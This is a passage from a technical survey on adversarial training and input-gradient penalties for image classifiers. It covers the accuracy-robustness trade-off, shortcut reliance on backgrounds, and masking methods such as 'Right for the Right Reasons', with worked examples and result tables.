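The factor comes from inputs on which the strong feature and the weak features indicate different classes. Without an adversary, nearly all of these inputs come from the 5% of cases in which the strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier has to follow the weak features. But an adversary can shift the weak features in the other 95% of cases to produce identical inputs. Since the classifier cannot distinguish these from the natural inputs, following the weak features makes it right on the 5% and wrong on the 95%.

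Standard training does not find the robust classifier. In a version with slightly more informative weak features, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a support vector machine, a common kind of linear classifier, has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy after standard training. The same classifier trained adversarially relies on the strong feature and has clean and robust accuracy $p$.

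### Recognizable features

The features that survive adversarial training look more familiar to people. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would affect the answer most. The plots looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. When they attacked the adversarially trained networks with changes much larger than the limit used in training, the altered images often looked like real members of another class.

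In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly on ResNet-50 networks. They altered one photograph to match a second in the network's last internal layer, as Ilyas and colleagues did to filter training images. The altered photograph still looked like the first one with a standard network, but came to look like the second with a robust network, even when the second showed a kind of object absent from the training data or when the starting point was random noise. Matching the two photographs in a robust network's last layer also took changes far larger than the training limit, so training against small changes had affected how the network responded to much larger ones. When they altered images to excite a single unit of the layer, robust networks produced recognizable patterns and standard ones mostly did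 not.

Most of this evidence consists of pictures for the reader to compare. It supports the claim that robust networks use features people can see, which is weaker than the claim that they use features people would endorse. If a network stored only the background of each photograph, altering one image to match the network's representation of a second would make it resemble the second photograph's background, which people would also recognize.

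### Greater reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can in fact push a network towards visible shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explained why with a linear model that predicts a number from core features and from shortcut features correlated with them. They showed that the adversarial loss for weights $\theta$ equals

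$$c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error, $\epsilon$ is the adversary's limit, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The adversary's whole effect is a penalty on the size of the weights. How the formula measures that size depends on how the limit is set.

If the adversary's change is limited in total size, measured as the square root of the summed squares (an ℓ2 limit), the penalty uses the same measure for the weights. A weight of 1 on a core feature has size 1, while weights of 0.5 on the core feature and 0.5 on a shortcut have size 0.71. Splitting the weight is safer because the adversary has to divide its change between the two features. A cap on each value separately (an ℓ∞ limit, like the 8/255 above) leads to a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so splitting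 gains nothing. But if the shortcut's values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of 0.17 on the shortcut has the same effect as 0.5 did. The sum falls to 0.67, so using the shortcut lowers the penalty again.

A photograph's background is a large-scale feature of this kind, since it often covers most of the image and differs strongly between classes. To test the theory on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues examined 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, using two network sizes and five strengths of each kind of limit. They compared these with standard networks of the same sizes.

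One test used ImageNet-9, in which objects are pasted onto new backgrounds. The background gap is the accuracy a network loses when the new background comes from a random class instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten networks trained with a total-size limit and five of the ten trained with a per-value limit had a larger gap than the standard networks. One ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy to random backgrounds, against 9.7% for the standard version. On Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and retrained only its last layer. All ten total-size networks and six of the ten per-value networks lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than the standard network did.

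Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could explain some of these losses. To check this, Moayeri and colleagues compared the networks' accuracy on two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise and blur but doesn't change which background goes with which object, and every network kept about the same fraction of its ImageNet accuracy on it. On ObjectNet, which contains photos people took of objects around their homes, the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction than the others. This fits the background explanation, although ObjectNet also changes the angle and position of objects.

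The evidence is mixed for per-value limits. When the researchers added noise either to the object or to its surroundings, networks trained with these limits were relatively less sensitive to the object on a dataset of ten classes, but not on one with a thousand. They suggest that backgrounds differ less between a thousand finely divided classes, which would make them smaller-scale features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) also reports counterexamples to the effect at smaller attack limits.

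Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a shortcut can make a network more robust to adversarial attacks. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red for half the classes and slightly green for the other half, with some exceptions, and kept the same pattern in the test set. As the tint became more reliable, the network's accuracy under attack improved by up to four times as much as its accuracy on clean images.

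The strong feature in the linear example could just as well be a shortcut. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training photographs show a bird against the matching background. If the only other evidence were a hundred faint details of plumage, robust training would make the classifier rely on the background and ignore the plumage. The classifier would then be right on 95% of new photographs from the same source, but wrong about every bird on a mismatched background. Banning *c* in this way doesn't determine whether the classifier uses *a* or *b*, and may make *b* more likely.

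### The measured cost

The cleanest way to measure the loss of accuracy is to train the same network repeatedly and change only the perturbation limit. Hou and Liu (2026) did this for several datasets in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step attack that can change each value by at most 8/255.

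| Limit in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 69.8% | 5.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% | 66.1% | 10.8% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 61.1% | 15.9% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% | 20.1% |

Clean accuracy fell with every increase in the limit, for a total drop of 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. A limit of 2/255, already enough to reverse the imaginary coat texture, lowered accuracy by 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100.

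These are small networks trained with a plain version of the method. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a broader comparison, between the clean accuracy of standard models and that of all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. Papers on robustness usually omit this comparison. Bunzel matched almost every robust model to a standard model of the same architecture, or of a similar one where no published figure existed.

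| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean gap, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, total size 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

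The most robust models trail the best standard model of any design by 5.9, 4.0, 21.0 and 12.2 points respectively. At least three robust models beat their matched baseline, but none by more than 0.4 points.

The exact matches are more reliable than the approximate ones, especially for CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its approximate match, which implies that the match scored 95.34%. He gives the same figure for that standard network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset, so the approximate CIFAR-100 gaps are probably too large. However, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models trained on additional data, which would have raised their clean accuracy and made the loss from adversarial training look smaller.

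The models on the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, and the later ones are better. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, although part of this must come from better architectures. The basic method still reduces accuracy. The networks that Hou and Liu trained with it in 2026 for their comparisons lost between 9 and 20 points at the strongest limit.

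### Is the cost inherent?

Whether better methods could remove this loss of accuracy depends on what the fragile features contribute. In the linear example, they carry information that the strong feature lacks, so losing them must reduce accuracy however much data the learner has. In the cow-and-camel example, the visible features already determine the label, so the learner doesn't need the fragile ones. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, the first example is a structural conflict and the second is underspecification. Researchers disagree about which example real image datasets resemble.

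Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict. In their experiments, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed inputs when the training set was small, particularly for handwritten digits, but reduced it when the training set was large. If a shortage of data caused the loss, one would expect the reverse.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found the reverse. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled data. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved that for a simple model and a weak adversary, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

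Adversarial training can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which is surprising because it adds correct information, namely that certain altered images keep their labels. Raghunathan and colleagues showed how this can happen with a linear model that has three weights, of which the first two are truly 1 and 0. The training data determine only the third weight, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the first two to 0. Adding one correct example reveals that the first two weights sum to 1, and the smallest weights that fit are now 0.5 and 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the first two inputs have variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75. The error rises because choosing the smallest weights splits the sum equally, when all of it belongs to the first weight. The problem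 would disappear with enough data to determine every weight.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images with different labels are, taking the distance between two images to be the largest difference in any one colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes were 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. In three other datasets, the separation was more than twice the limit, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

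If all images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than $r$. Such a change leaves the image within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The classes in the linear example are not separated this way, because their normal distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

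Their measurements are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. Suppose the same check were run on 50,000 examples drawn from the linear task, with an adversary who can shift each feature by 0.6. To pass, every two examples from opposite classes would need to be more than 1.2 apart on at least one feature. The probability that a given pair is closer than this on all 100 weak features is about $10^{-25}$, so the sample would almost certainly pass. Yet Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier for this task is both highly accurate and robust. In many dimensions, samples lie far apart even when the distributions they come from overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured data, not distributions, and expect good results only on test sets like the ones they checked.

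*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that a learner can find it from data. It describes a family of tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple learner can always reach 100% clean accuracy on these tasks, because the sign of one coordinate gives the label.

Raghunathan and colleagues offer a simpler argument that robust and accurate classifiers exist, which is that people are such classifiers. The argument is strong for datasets that people labeled by looking at the images, because the visible content must then be enough to determine the label. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore. The argument is also weaker when labels come from another source. If a biopsy supplies the label for a photograph of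 a skin lesion, the visible features may not be enough for a diagnosis, and features people can't see could provide additional evidence.

### Reducing the cost with data and better training

If limited data cause much of the loss of accuracy, unlabelled images should help. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which a standard network labels a large set of new images and a second network then trains adversarially on these and the original data. They proved that this removes the trade-off completely for the linear model, given unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images and limited perturbations to 8/255 per value.

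| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The loss in accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, if one compares each robust method with the standard method that used the same images. The loss also depends on what the designer bans. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to withstand rotations and small shifts of the image, its clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, while its accuracy on the worst rotation or shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. The orientation of a photograph is evidently of little use to a network in identifying what is in it.

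Self-training can leave goal ambiguity unresolved because the first network labels the extra images. Those images could include cows on sand, and the second, robust network would then have to ignore the texture there too. But if the first network learned the background rule, it would label those cows "camel", and the second network would learn the same error.

Yang and colleagues examined the training methods for the cause of the accuracy loss and found severe overfitting. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, helped on photographs of house numbers, where the best robust method came within 1.5 points of standard training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2%,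 still almost nine points below standard training.

Together these results suggest that data and method account for a good part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. No experiment has had enough data to show whether the rest would also disappear.

More recent work varies the strength of the attack from image to image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, identified borderline CIFAR-10 training images, which the network classified correctly but which an attack of less than 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Cutting the training attack on these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255, or removing it, affected clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. Doing the same to the remaining images destroyed much of the robustness. They infer that full-strength attacks on the borderline images mostly add noise and make the boundary between classes needlessly complicated. Their method uses weaker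 attacks on those images. It also penalizes the network when its prediction for a blend of two attacked copies of an image differs from the same blend of its predictions for each copy. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than 14 related methods. However, the weaker attack may not exclude a feature that a designer wants to exclude. Reversing the coat texture takes a change of about 2/255, so the network could go on using it around the borderline images.

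Hou and Liu instead trained one network on many limits at once and gave it the expected strength of the attack as an extra input. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% under the 8/255 attack, with only 4.6% more parameters. Separate networks trained for each condition scored 95.1% and 43.1%. The method did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where a wider network scored 21.8% under the strongest attack, compared with 39.6% for a network trained specifically for that attack. Much of the recovered clean accuracy probably comes from letting the network use fragile features again when the operator sets the expected attack to zero. These include any features that the operator wanted to exclude for reasons unrelated to attackers.

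## Penalizing input gradients on features marked irrelevant

A person can easily tell the animal from the background, which adversarial training cannot do, and gradient penalties put that judgement into the training loss. A person or a program makes a mask that marks the parts of each input that should not affect the answer, and training then penalizes the model for being sensitive to those parts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the method for differentiable models, which include most neural networks.

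### The loss, term by term

Their loss has three terms:

$$-\sum_{n}\log p_{c_n}(x_n) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n}\,\sum_{d\in M_n}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|\theta\|^2, \qquad \text{where } s_n = \sum_{k}\log p_k(x_n).$$

Here $p_k(x_n)$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $x_n$, and $c_n$ is the correct class. The mask $M_n$ lists the features of that example marked as irrelevant, and $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$.

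The first term is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. The second term, which is new, sums the squared input gradients over the parts of each example marked irrelevant. An input gradient measures how fast the model's output changes as that part of the input changes. Examples without marks add nothing to this term, so a designer doesn't have to annotate all the data. The third term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights $\theta$.

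The penalty uses the gradient of $s_n$, the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. This sum is highest when the model gives every class the same probability, so Ross and colleagues described it in a conference talk as a measure of distance from total uncertainty. A large gradient on a marked pixel means changing that pixel would noticeably change the model's confidence in its answer. Using only the predicted class gave similar but slightly less stable results, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary.

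The penalty shrinks the gradients on irrelevant parts, where the right value is always zero. One could instead try to enlarge the gradients on relevant parts, but nobody knows how large they should be. Even these should often be small, since a model that is confident about a clear photograph of a cow should hardly react to a small change in the cow. A later method, HINT, rewards attention to relevant regions, but Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that this does not guarantee that the model avoids the shortcut.

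The penalty weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose by the usual method, accuracy on held-out data, because held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, and a model that uses it will score well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the cross-entropy has little effect on training and the model does no better than guessing.

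### A two-feature example by hand

A model with two inputs shows what the penalty does. Let $x_1$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let $x_2$ be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. As before, the two always match in training, so both inputs equal the label. A logistic model gives "cow" the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

In training, $z$ is $w_1 + w_2$ for a photograph of a cow and $-(w_1 + w_2)$ for a photograph of a camel, so the cross-entropy depends only on the sum of the weights. Any two weights that add up to 4 give the correct label a probability of 98.2%.

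Now mark the background as irrelevant. The sum of the log probabilities is $\log p + \log(1-p)$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $1 - 2p$. By the chain rule, the penalty for one photograph, before multiplying by $\lambda_1$, is

$$\left(w_2\,(1-2p)\right)^2.$$

When the weights add up to 4, $(1-2p)^2$ is 0.93 for every training photograph, so the penalty depends only on $w_2$.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Cross-entropy per photograph | Penalty per photograph | Sum of squared weights | Probability of "cow" for a cow on sand |
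|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 3.72 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.93 | 10 | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 16 | 98% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 14.87 | 16 | 2% |

Without the penalty, weight decay favours the first row, because splitting the weight equally gives the smallest sum of squared weights. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a neural network that behaved the same way. Either of two coordinates alone could separate the classes perfectly, but the network learned a diagonal boundary that used both.

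With the penalty, the third row is best. Weight decay works against it, since its sum doubles from 8 to 16, but weight decay is very weak at the settings Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments ($\lambda_1 = 1000$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$). If the weights still add up to 4, a single marked photograph is enough to push $w_2$ below one millionth. The model fits the training data exactly as well as before, but it now classifies a cow on sand as "cow" instead of giving both answers even odds.

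The example also suggests why the loss uses logarithms. The gradient of the plain probability is $w_2\,p(1-p)$, which is only 0.035 in the first row, compared with 1.93 for the log version. A penalty on the plain probability would fade as the model became confident. The log version also worked best in practice.

The penalty is also zero when $p = 1/2$, whatever the value of $w_2$, so a model can reduce it by becoming less confident. Suppose the first input is missing and the marked background is the only way to predict the label. With $\lambda_1 = 1000$ and no weight decay, the best value of $w_2$ is about 0.08. The model's confidence in the correct label falls to 52%, which is still above one half, so it still classifies every training photograph correctly by its background.

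### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested whether a mask could make a network switch rules. They made 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true, so either rule was enough to classify every image. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead.

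This took about 1,000 annotated examples (5% of the dataset) when they were scattered through training at random, but only 50 (0.2%) when every training batch included annotated examples. A random batch of 256 images would contain fewer than one of those 50 on average, so many updates would not involve the penalty. The switch was also gradual, and the network used a mixture of the two rules over a wide range of penalty weights and annotation counts.

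Masks could also reduce the amount of training data needed. When the mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. When it covered the corners, accuracy on small training sets was worse than with no mask. The top-row rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can all differ in 24 ways but four corners can match in only four.

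Decoy MNIST adds a small grey square to a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade reveals the digit in training but is random in the test set. An unpenalized network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in testing. Penalizing input gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to 96%, the same as the network achieves on ordinary digits. Guessing would give 10%, so even the unpenalized network had learned something about the digits that the penalty could strengthen.

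The third dataset, Iris-Cancer, joins four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumours, and either set can help predict which of two classes an example belongs to. Average test accuracy was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test data. After training with the iris measurements marked as irrelevant, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them. In this case the designer could have deleted the four iris columns instead. The penalty is more useful when the irrelevant part moves from one example to the next, as the grey squares do, or when the annotator may have marked it imprecisely.

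### What the variants penalize

A pixel's gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to that pixel, so penalizing gradients is better suited to an irrelevant grey square than to an irrelevant colour or shape. Later methods keep the structure of the loss but penalize a different measure of how much the model relies on irrelevant features.

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalizes the contribution of a whole group of features. Contextual decomposition measures this contribution by splitting each layer's output into a part $\beta$ from the chosen group and a part $\gamma$ from everything else. The penalty is the distance between the final $\beta$ and a target set by the designer, usually zero.

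Penalizing the contributions of single pixels can discourage reliance on colour, because single pixels show colour but not shape. In one test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test set. The pixel penalty raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while a gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Even 31.0% is poor for a digit classifier. On Decoy MNIST, where position identifies the shortcut, the gradient penalty did slightly better, with 99.0% accuracy against 97.2%.

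They also used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones include a coloured patch. On images without patches, they measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. It was 0.87 with no penalty, 0.89 with their penalty and 0.75 with a gradient penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient penalty, because memory limits forced them to use small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings. Dropping the images with patches from the training set is much simpler than adding their penalty and worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.88.

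The penalty can also push a feature's importance towards a target above zero. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Rieger and colleagues trained a network to give race more importance, so that it could learn how other features relate to race. Among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly labelled high-risk fell from 47% to 39%. Hiding race from the network reduced that share only to 44%. A feature that people would rule out may therefore help a model correct for a bias elsewhere in the data.

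Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) made the method interactive in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. A user sees the model's prediction and a heat map of the regions that influenced it, then marks any region that should not matter, and training continues with the correction. They also moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, which represents larger visual patterns but still preserves their approximate locations.

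Their main test used images of sugar-beet leaves, some infected with a fungus, lying on a nutrient jelly. With hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, a network detected infection with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), but it recognized infected samples by the jelly. A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason, so the researchers masked everything except the leaf, and accuracy fell to 95%. When they removed the shortcut by replacing the test backgrounds with an average colour, the corrected network outscored the original by 82% to 50% or 87% to 81%, depending on how they computed the average.

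*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) considers how a marked feature affects training as well as how it affects the model's answer. It uses an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were slightly different. The full calculation involves the inverse of a very large matrix of second derivatives, which the method replaces with the identity matrix. That leaves $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$, which measures how changing an input feature changes the gradient that updates the weights. The method multiplies this term by the input gradient and squares the result, so a marked feature is penalized only if it affects both the training update and the answer.

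One test of the influence penalty used photographs of horses and dogs, where the shortcut was a source tag in the corner of some horse pictures. With the tag area scrambled, accuracy was 71% without a penalty, 81% with a gradient penalty and 84% with the influence penalty. With everything else scrambled instead, a model that ignored the tag should score about 50%, but the scores were 74%, 65% and 76%, respectively. The influence penalty had made the network better at using the animal, but the network could still use the tag area alone as well as before. The results on leaf images were more convincing. With the leaf scrambled, accuracy fell from 70% without a penalty to 51% with the influence penalty, and with the background scrambled, it rose from 50% to 62%.

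All these methods slow training down. Friedrich and colleagues timed them on Decoy MNIST with the same network and hardware.

| Method | What it penalizes in the marked region | Penalty weight | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing | None | 96 s |
| Ross and colleagues | Gradient at the pixels | 10 | 492 s |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Sensitivity at the last convolutional layer | 1 | 291 s |
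| Rieger and colleagues | Contribution of the region to the output | 1,000,000 | 451 s |
| Shao and colleagues | Influence on the weights times the gradient | 100,000 | 1,009 s |

Penalizing pixel gradients is slow because training has to differentiate a gradient. Contextual decomposition avoids this, and Rieger and colleagues report that it needs much less computation than gradient penalties when only the last layers of an existing network are retrained. The methods' penalty weights differ by a factor of a million because their raw penalties differ so much in size, so a weight that works for one method does not indicate what weight another needs.

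### Preference and exclusion

None of these penalties removes a hypothesis from the version space. All four pairs of weights in the two-feature example fit the training data equally well with or without a mask. The penalty ranks them by how much they rely on the background, and the learner picks the one that relies on it least.

Schramowski and colleagues also tried adding counterexamples, which are copies of a training image with the user-marked part randomized and the label kept. Once the data include a cow pasted onto sand and labelled "cow", the background rule no longer fits. In the two-feature example, a counterexample rules out every pair of weights in which $w_2$ is at least as large as $w_1$, but $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 1$ still fit the data. On a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85%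 with either three counterexamples per image or a gradient penalty. Counterexamples work with any kind of model, but someone has to decide how to alter the marked part sensibly, which Ross and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The penalty is deliberately soft. Human masks can be wrong, and a model that is only discouraged from using a marked feature can still use it if the evidence is strong enough. But this also means the model can keep relying on a shortcut when the permitted features are weak predictors. Schramowski and colleagues repeated the leaf experiment with ordinary colour images, which lack many of the wavelengths that reveal the infection. They tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely.

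A penalty of zero guarantees less in a deep network than in the two-feature example. In a logistic model, $w_2 = 0$ removes the background's effect on every prediction, but a deep network can be insensitive to small changes in the background of each training photograph and still change its prediction when sand replaces the grass.

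## Ignoring a feature at the training points and ignoring it everywhere

A gradient penalty measures a model's slope only at the training inputs. Take the two-feature example again, with $x_1$ for the animal and $x_2$ for the background, and give the model a curved score instead of a linear one:

$$z = 6x_2 - 2x_2^3.$$

This rule does not use the animal. Its score is 4 on grass ($x_2 = 1$) and −4 on sand ($x_2 = -1$), so it gives the correct label a probability of 98.2% on every training photograph, as the linear rules did. Its slope with respect to the background is $6 - 6x_2^2$, which is zero at 1 and −1. The gradient penalty is therefore zero, although the rule's answer depends only on the background and it gives the label "cow" a probability of only 2% for a cow on sand.

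A model is locally insensitive to a feature if its gradient with respect to that feature is zero at every training input. It is globally insensitive if changing the feature never changes the output. The two properties are equivalent in a linear model but not in a deep network.

### Gradients as a training signal

In high dimensions, ignoring a feature at the training points is much weaker than ignoring it everywhere. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all the data but almost any chosen gradients. Real images lie on a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. Fitting the data determines how the output changes along that surface, but most directions lead off it, and the gradients in those directions are left unconstrained. A network can therefore lower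 a penalty on its gradients without changing how it classifies real images.

The gradient at one image is also a poor guide to the gradient at nearby images. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that completely altered the heat maps of important regions but left the network's output almost constant.

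Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, compared methods that train a network to use corresponding regions in an image and a transformed copy, such as its mirror image. Two earlier methods, which match gradient-based heat maps, reduced accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 93.6% to 91.9% and 92.6%. They did not make the regions the network used more consistent, with overlap scores of 0.14 before and 0.14 and 0.13 after. The paper's own method, which finds important regions by testing which parts of the image sustain the prediction, raised the overlap score to 0.27 and reduced accuracy by 0.3 points. Some of this advantage may come from the measurement, since the method's strongest gains in locating objects appeared when the evaluation used the same search method as training.

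### When a local penalty works globally

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that a gradient penalty makes a model ignore a feature everywhere only if the model is very smooth. To see why, suppose a rule's slope could change by at most $B$ per unit of $x_2$. If the rule is flat at sand and at grass, which are two units apart, its score can rise by at most $B$ between them. The curved rule above needs a rise of 8, so a limit of $B = 1$ would exclude it.

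Their Theorem 1 makes a similar argument for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. In these models a length scale sets how far an input must move before the output changes much. Let $r$ be the expected value of one over the squared length scale, so a small $r$ means smooth functions. If the learner sees the training labels and is also told that the slope in $x_2$ is zero at every training point, then

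$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; 2\delta r\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides constants. Those constants depend on the labels and can be negative, so the formula is better read as showing how the change scales than as a guaranteed minimum. To keep the change small far from the training points, the designer has to make $r$ small.

Neural networks have no separate smoothness setting for each feature. The usual way to make them smoother is weight decay, which smooths the response to the animal as well as to the background and can stop the network from learning a complicated rule about the animal. Heo and colleagues showed the effect of weight decay with a small network and two-dimensional data. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was vertical at every training point, as intended, but curved in between.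 Strong weight decay straightened it.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, later found that smoothing may produce much of the benefit usually credited to masks. They varied the weight decay and the share of training images with masks on Decoy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with a grey square that reveals the label. The accuracy of models trained with the gradient penalty fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly depended on the share of masked images.

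### Perturbing only the marked region

Heo and colleagues' alternative is to change the marked pixels and require the same answer. If $m$ is 1 for pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, the loss for one image is

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $\kappa$ limits the change to each pixel and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. This is adversarial training confined to the mask. Because a person has already ruled the region irrelevant, $\kappa$ can be far larger than a change that viewers would overlook.

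They tried three ways to approximate the maximum. One averages the loss over random noise in the marked region. Another uses projected gradient descent with seven steps. The third, interval bound propagation, gives every marked pixel a range and calculates a range for each unit in the network that must contain all its possible values. If a unit computes $2u - v$, with $u$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $v$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Training then uses the worst case within the calculated ranges, with the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class. These ranges can be wider than the true ones. If $v$ always equals $u - 0.3$, the true range is only 0.7 to 0.9, but the method ignores the relation between $u$ and $v$, and the excess width can grow from layer to layer.

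Theorem 2 bounds the effect of the irrelevant feature after this kind of training:

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from any input to the training data, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from any input to one on which robust training achieved a low loss. Training against better attacks lowers $C$, so a designer can reduce the bound without smoothing the whole model.

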